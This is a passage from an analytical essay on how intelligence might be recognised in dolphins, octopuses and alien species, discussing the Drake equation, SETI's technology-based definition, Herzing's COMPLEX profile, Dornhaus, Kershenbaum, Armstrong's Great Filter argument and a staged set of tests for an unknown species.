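- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life evolves.
- fi is the fraction of cases in which that life becomes intelligent.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that develop detectable technology.
- L is the average number of years for which they stay detectable.

Lilly claimed that intelligence had arisen twice on Earth, and according to daviddarling.info, this encouraged the group to set fi at 1. But fi was meant to cover intelligence comparable to ours, and neither Lilly's tapes nor later research has provided evidence of that in dolphins.

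Dolphins also complicate the next term, fc. Fifty years after the meeting, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake put both fi and fc at 1 because he thought that toolmaking leads inevitably to advanced technology. In the same interview he called dolphins intelligent but incapable of ever developing technology, and said that they might have to be left out. If fc is 1, they do have to be left out, so anyone who counts dolphins as intelligent must accept a lower value for fc.

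Silence from other planets could mean that intelligence is rare or that few intelligent species build transmitters. Suppose every intelligent species builds them and the first six terms of the Drake equation multiply to 1. Then N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, equals L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. If L is 10,000, the figure Drake usually gave, there are 10,000 civilisations to detect. If only one intelligent species in a hundred builds transmitters, N falls to 100. N also falls to 100 if every intelligent species builds them but intelligence is a hundred times rarer. Astronomers could not tell these two galaxies apart by listening, although the first contains a hundred times as many intelligent species.

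### Why the search equates intelligence with technology

*Life, the Universe, and SETI in a Nutshell* (Tarter, 2004) defined intelligence as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters". Tarter, a leading SETI researcher, chose this definition because telescopes can find transmitters. She admitted that it contains all our human biases, but thought nothing could be done about them until someone discovers life unlike ours.

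The definition does give astronomers a usable test. A natural radio source contains an enormous number of atoms or molecules, so its signal spreads over many frequencies, over a long time, or both. Multiplying the signal's range of frequencies by its duration therefore gives a number far greater than 1. Engineers can get this number down to about 1, the lowest value physics allows, with a long, pure tone or a very short pulse. If such a signal seemed to come from a distant star, it would be good evidence of a transmitter there, provided it did not come from our own equipment. Tarter called telling alien signals from our own the biggest challenge for SETI.

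*Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) defines intelligence, in the names "SETI" and "ETI" only, as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect. It advises against using "intelligent" to mean "technological" anywhere else. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and the Use of Tools* (2011) had suggested "Search for Extraterrestrial Technology" as a more accurate name, but the committee thought "SETI" was too well established to change.

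By Tarter's definition, nobody alive in 1850 was intelligent, although people then had the same brains as we do. A dolphin-like species would never qualify, because it has no hands to build with and, being confined to an ocean, no fire or means of processing ores. Its calls would not leave the water. Cooper concludes in *Dolphin Studies Could Reveal Secrets of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that the universe could be full of such minds without our ever knowing it.

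None of this makes the definition a bad one for choosing what to point a telescope at. But if astronomers look only for transmitters and find none, it would be a mistake to conclude that intelligence is rare. That would be the argument from silence again, except that it assumes an intelligent species would build a transmitter rather than converse with humans.

DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, argues that astrobiologists should look for traces of intelligence from before the invention of radio. On Earth, that record begins with stone tools about 3.3 million years old, and archaeologists can recognise a worked flint without knowing who made it or why. DeMarines proposes measuring such objects by their assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build something from its basic parts, reusing any piece already made. The word BANANA, for example, takes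 four steps: join N to A, B to A, BA to NA, and BANA to another NA. An object that needs many steps is very unlikely to form by chance.

Nobody has yet applied the index systematically to tools. A more basic problem is that chemists developed it to distinguish the products of life from those of lifeless chemistry. A leaf contains molecules that could not form by chance, but no mind designed them. To detect minds, researchers would need a second threshold that separates what thinking creatures make from what all living things make, and they don't have one. The method would also miss dolphins. DeMarines points out that a whale's song leaves no trace unless someone records it.

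### Herzing's profile of five kinds of mind

Herzing's COMPLEX profile scores species separately on five dimensions instead of ranking them by their likeness to humans. Specialists give an organism 1 to 10 points for each of four attributes in each dimension, so the maximum per dimension is 40. Herzing gives one worked example but does not name the organism.

| Dimension | Attributes | Scores | Total |
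|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, labelled EQ | Brain-to-body ratio, density of neurons, specialised areas, folding | 10 + 9 + 10 + 10 | 39 |
| Communication signals | Senses used, natural repertoire, information-theory measures, symbols and coordination | 8 + 7 + 5 + 5 | 25 |
| Individual complexity | Personality, role of the individual, leadership, flexibility of roles | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 7 |
| Social complexity | Group living, alliances, variation in networks, culture | 9 + 9 + 5 + 7 | 30 |
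| Interaction with other species | Natural interactions, altruism, sensory gap to humans, ability to adopt human ways | 8 + 6 + 8 + 6 | 28 |

Herzing then plots the five totals on five axes and joins the points to give each organism a shape. She compares these shapes rather than the sums of the totals, because very different animals could have the same sum.

| Case | Shape |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | High to medium in all five dimensions |
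| Octopus | High for brain and signals, low for the other three |
| Bee | High for signals and social complexity, low for the other three |
| Microbe | High for social complexity and interaction with other species |
| Machine | High for brain, signals and social complexity |

The profile's main strength is that its shapes make it harder to say that one species is simply cleverer than another. The scores behind them are weak. Herzing thanks seven people for help with the scoring, so each of the five cases probably had only one or two judges. They included Richard Connor, from the Shark Bay studies, and Adam Pack and Thad Starner, who worked on Herzing's dolphin interfaces. She accepts that specialists can easily favour the animals they study, and recommends a larger pool of scorers.

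Another problem is that an attribute scores zero if nobody has data on it, so a little-studied species can seem simpler than it is. If researchers had never applied information theory to the animal in the example, its total for signals would be 20 instead of 25. This would be a serious fault in a tool for assessing unknown species, because there would be hardly any data on them at first.

Herzing partly concedes that the dimensions reflect human interests, writing that the scoring did not necessarily reduce human bias, though it gave less weight to language. Two of the attributes, the sensory gap to humans and the ability to adopt human ways, explicitly measure a species against us. The specialists also questioned whether an insect's mushroom bodies, structures involved in learning, count as a brain, and whether a visual mirror test suits an animal that relies on sound.

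The profile also leaves out what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence, since none of its twenty attributes is the ability to solve a new problem. Herzing does not discuss this omission. An octopus scores low in three dimensions largely because it lives alone, while microbes score well for living in dense networks. The profile is more useful as a description of how an organism lives than as a measure of intelligence, and that description could help observers decide how to test the organism.

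### Clever aliens and human-like aliens

The biologist Anna Dornhaus separates two questions that SETI's definition of intelligence combines. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, she argues that problem-solving is probably common wherever there is complex life, but minds like ours are probably rare.

The first half of Dornhaus's argument is about the advantages and disadvantages of learning. Some cactus bees feed from a single kind of cactus and inherit their way of finding and handling its flowers. Bumblebees can learn to use almost any flower, but a young one wastes time finding out what a flower is. Learning is worth this lost time when an animal's surroundings change from one generation to the next and its senses can pick up reliable clues about what to do. If the surroundings never change, inherited behaviour avoids the delay, and if the clues are unreliable, learning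 doesn't help. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms, for example, are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water, where there are no reliable ones, are not. Conditions that favour learning have occurred repeatedly on Earth, and Dornhaus sees no reason why they should not occur elsewhere.

She thinks human-like intelligence is rare because it evolved in only one of roughly 10 million species, and only in the last 250,000 years or so, after life had existed for billions of years. Communication, by contrast, has probably existed for more than half of Earth's history.

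If each of 10 million species on a planet independently had a one-in-10-million chance of evolving a mind like ours, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 63%. The one-in-10-million figure therefore gives no reason to think that few planets with life produce such a mind. It isn't good evidence that many do, either, because it comes from a single planet, and nobody would be doing the calculation on a planet where no such mind had evolved. Dornhaus acknowledges that the implications depend on how many species other planets have and that related species are not independent trials.

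The late appearance of intelligence on Earth is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Drake argued that the first intelligent species on any planet will find that it is the only one there, and will have no reason to be surprised. We would see a single late arrival whether minds like ours were a freak accident or evolve regularly but take billions of years.

Dornhaus argues that life on the savannah doesn't explain human intelligence, because many other large mammals lived there too, and neither does being a clever, social primate, because there are many of those. She thinks the most plausible remaining explanation is sexual selection, in which a trait evolves because it attracts mates, even if it makes survival harder. Such traits, like peacocks' tails, tend to evolve fast, differ greatly between related species and have no obvious use. If the human brain is one of them, it would be as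 rare as a peacock's tail.

The sexual selection hypothesis has several weak points. Dornhaus writes that a scientific explanation of human intelligence must predict how intelligent other, unstudied species will be. Sexual selection does this badly, because the trait it exaggerates is essentially arbitrary, so nobody could predict which species would get a large brain and which a large tail. Her objection to the savannah explanation applies here as well, since many other primates choose their mates and none of them has a mind like ours. Peahens lack the peacock's famous tail, but women and men are about equally intelligent, so both sexes would have to have chosen partners for their minds.

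Human intelligence also has obvious uses. She credits cooperation and culture with much of our species' success, and both would have helped people survive whether or not they also attracted mates. She could reply that these benefits came late, since early humans remained few while their brains were growing. That is reasonable, but it depends on patchy evidence about ancient populations.

Even aliens with minds like ours might not make contact. Drake calculated that if 99% of civilisations are detectable for 70 years and 1% deliberately transmit for a billion, civilisations are detectable for about 10 million years on average. His estimate of how many we could find therefore depends almost entirely on whether a few are generous enough to transmit for so long. Dornhaus expects such generosity to be rare, because evolution rewards individuals for reproducing, not for informing strangers. Intelligence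 helps an animal reach its goals but does not determine what they are.

Arik Kershenbaum, the zoologist who commented on the shared whistles of Sarasota, is more optimistic about how much we would recognise. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), he argues that living things face similar problems under natural selection everywhere, so alien bodies, societies and signals should be partly familiar. In an extract on Literary Hub, he compares chimpanzees with New Caledonian crows, which can use a short stick to fetch a longer one that reaches food. Most other descendants of the two species' last common ancestor lack such skill, so he concludes that intelligence evolved separately in the two lines, as it did in many others, and would also evolve on other planets. He also thinks that any intelligent alien must be able to learn which actions lead to which results.

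Kershenbaum and Dornhaus largely agree about problem-solving but differ over how far alien intelligence would resemble ours. Dornhaus stresses that accidents of history make it impossible to predict which skills will evolve, and that having one skill is a poor guide to having others. Kershenbaum leaves room for this, writing that if intelligence consists of separate skills for separate problems, aliens' experience may be so different from ours that neither side could recognise the other's intelligence.

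His comparison also shares a limit with every other example from Earth. Crows and chimpanzees developed their skills separately, but both inherited neurons, eyes and a capacity to learn from their common ancestor. The comparison shows that intelligence often evolves from these traits, but not how often life evolves the traits in the first place.

### From octopus to dolphin to the Great Filter

The galaxy contains an enormous number of stars, but we see no sign of civilisations spreading among them. Some theorists infer that at least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilisation must be extremely unlikely, and call it the Great Filter. We may already have passed it, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations like ours fail, and ours probably will too.

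In *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, Stuart Armstrong uses dolphins and octopuses to work out where the Great Filter might lie.

1. Our own intelligence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because only an intelligent species could ask the question. Chimpanzees don't help, because they are close relatives and probably inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they share with us.
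2. Dolphins are better evidence. Their last common ancestor with us was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs, so they became intelligent separately. Getting from that mammal to a dolphin must be fairly easy.
3. That mammal was probably less intelligent than a modern octopus.
4. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long and had the simplest possible brain. Getting from that animal to an octopus must also be fairly easy.
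5. Together, these steps lead from the simplest brain to a dolphin's, so the Great Filter probably doesn't lie between them.

Armstrong guesses that the Filter comes before the first central nervous system, but his argument is also consistent with a later one, for example between dolphin-like and human-like minds. Commenters on the post suggested that dolphins are held back at that stage because they have no limbs for making complicated tools, and octopuses because they die after mating and so can't pass a culture on to their young.

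Armstrong's argument is a more careful version of Lilly's claim at Green Bank that intelligence has arisen more than once. It requires dolphins to be only about as clever as the experiments suggest, and it doesn't count humans as evidence. But its two halves fit together only if octopuses, early mammals and dolphins belong on one scale, with the octopus somewhere between the simplest brain and a dolphin's. Armstrong admits that he is assuming something like a linear scale.

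It is doubtful that octopuses and mammals evolved the same abilities. In Herzing's profile, the octopus scores much like the dolphin for brain and signals but differs sharply in the other three dimensions. An early mammal may have been worse than an octopus at opening shells and better at recognising its relatives. If so, the octopus does not show that the mammal's abilities were easy to evolve.

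Armstrong replies that anyone who objects that octopuses lack social skills can repeat the argument with social insects. This shows that each ability can evolve on its own, but not that the two often evolve together, as they must to produce an animal like a dolphin. If one line of animals in ten evolves clever problem-solving, one in ten evolves complicated relationships, and the two are unrelated, only one in a hundred evolves both. Armstrong's argument is much stronger if each ability makes the other more likely to evolve, as supporters of the social brain hypothesis believe.

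All these animals also evolved on the same planet. If Earth is unusually good for brains, perhaps because its climate has been stable for so long, octopuses and dolphins had the same luck we did. The argument then shows only that intelligence evolves easily on planets like Earth, and most planets may be worse for it.

### Testing an unknown species without conversation

An observer who could not talk to an unfamiliar species would need several tests of its intelligence, because when high intelligence is rare, most species that pass a single good test may not be highly intelligent. Suppose that 100 species in 100,000 are highly intelligent, and that 90% of them pass a test, but so do 5% of the rest. Then 90 highly intelligent species and 4,995 others would pass, so a species that passes would have less than a 2% chance of being highly intelligent.

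| Tests passed | Intelligent species left | Other species left | Chance that a remaining species is intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 85% |

The improvement depends on the tests going wrong for different species. Three tests that all rely on sight would go wrong for the same ones. The table also shows that requiring a species to pass every test excludes 27 of the 100 intelligent species, so a species that fails an early test should still go on to the next. The tests below are in order, starting with what an observer could do from furthest away.

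1. **Look for technology.** Astronomers can search for artificial signals, or for waste heat, which *Imagining the Alien* (2026) describes as an inevitable result of processing energy and which therefore requires no wish to communicate. The likeliest false positives are interference from the observer's own equipment, such as the plane in Drake's first search, and natural sources that nobody has yet identified. The false negatives include dolphins, and humans for nearly all of their history.

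2. **Look for things the species has made.** Tools and buildings survive when their makers are absent or hiding. Instinctive builders cause false positives, and Wright and colleagues give a beaver's dam and the tunnels under an anthill as borderline cases. So does chemical change on a large scale, since microbes filled Earth's atmosphere with oxygen without planning to. Species that have nothing to build with, or no need to build, are the false negatives.

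3. **Find out what it can sense, and record its signals.** Calvin recalled that the Green Bank group thought nobody could make sense of an alien language from one side of a conversation, so the observer should record exchanges between two individuals. Patterns are a source of false positives, because dice and music can produce the same statistics as speech. An observer who records only sound will miss a species that signals by scent, and a solitary species may hardly signal at all.

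4. **Watch individuals for a long time.** The observer is looking for behaviour that changes when circumstances do. A fixed rule can look like understanding as long as nothing unusual happens. Dornhaus describes the reed warbler, which can pick out a cuckoo's egg that closely resembles its own but will then feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its young. False negatives arise when life is so steady that an intelligent animal has no reason to do anything new, or when the observer leaves too soon.

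5. **Set it new problems.** By this stage the observer knows which senses the species uses and what it wants, and can design problems to match. Each problem should come in a second version in which a fixed rule or an accidental cue from the experimenter would lead to the wrong answer. The problems should also be of many kinds, because a specialist can do brilliantly at one. A false positive is still possible if the animal has had enough practice to learn each version separately. Fear, boredom and small samples can all cause false negatives, so a failure should count against the species only if its members have shown that they notice the problem and want the reward.
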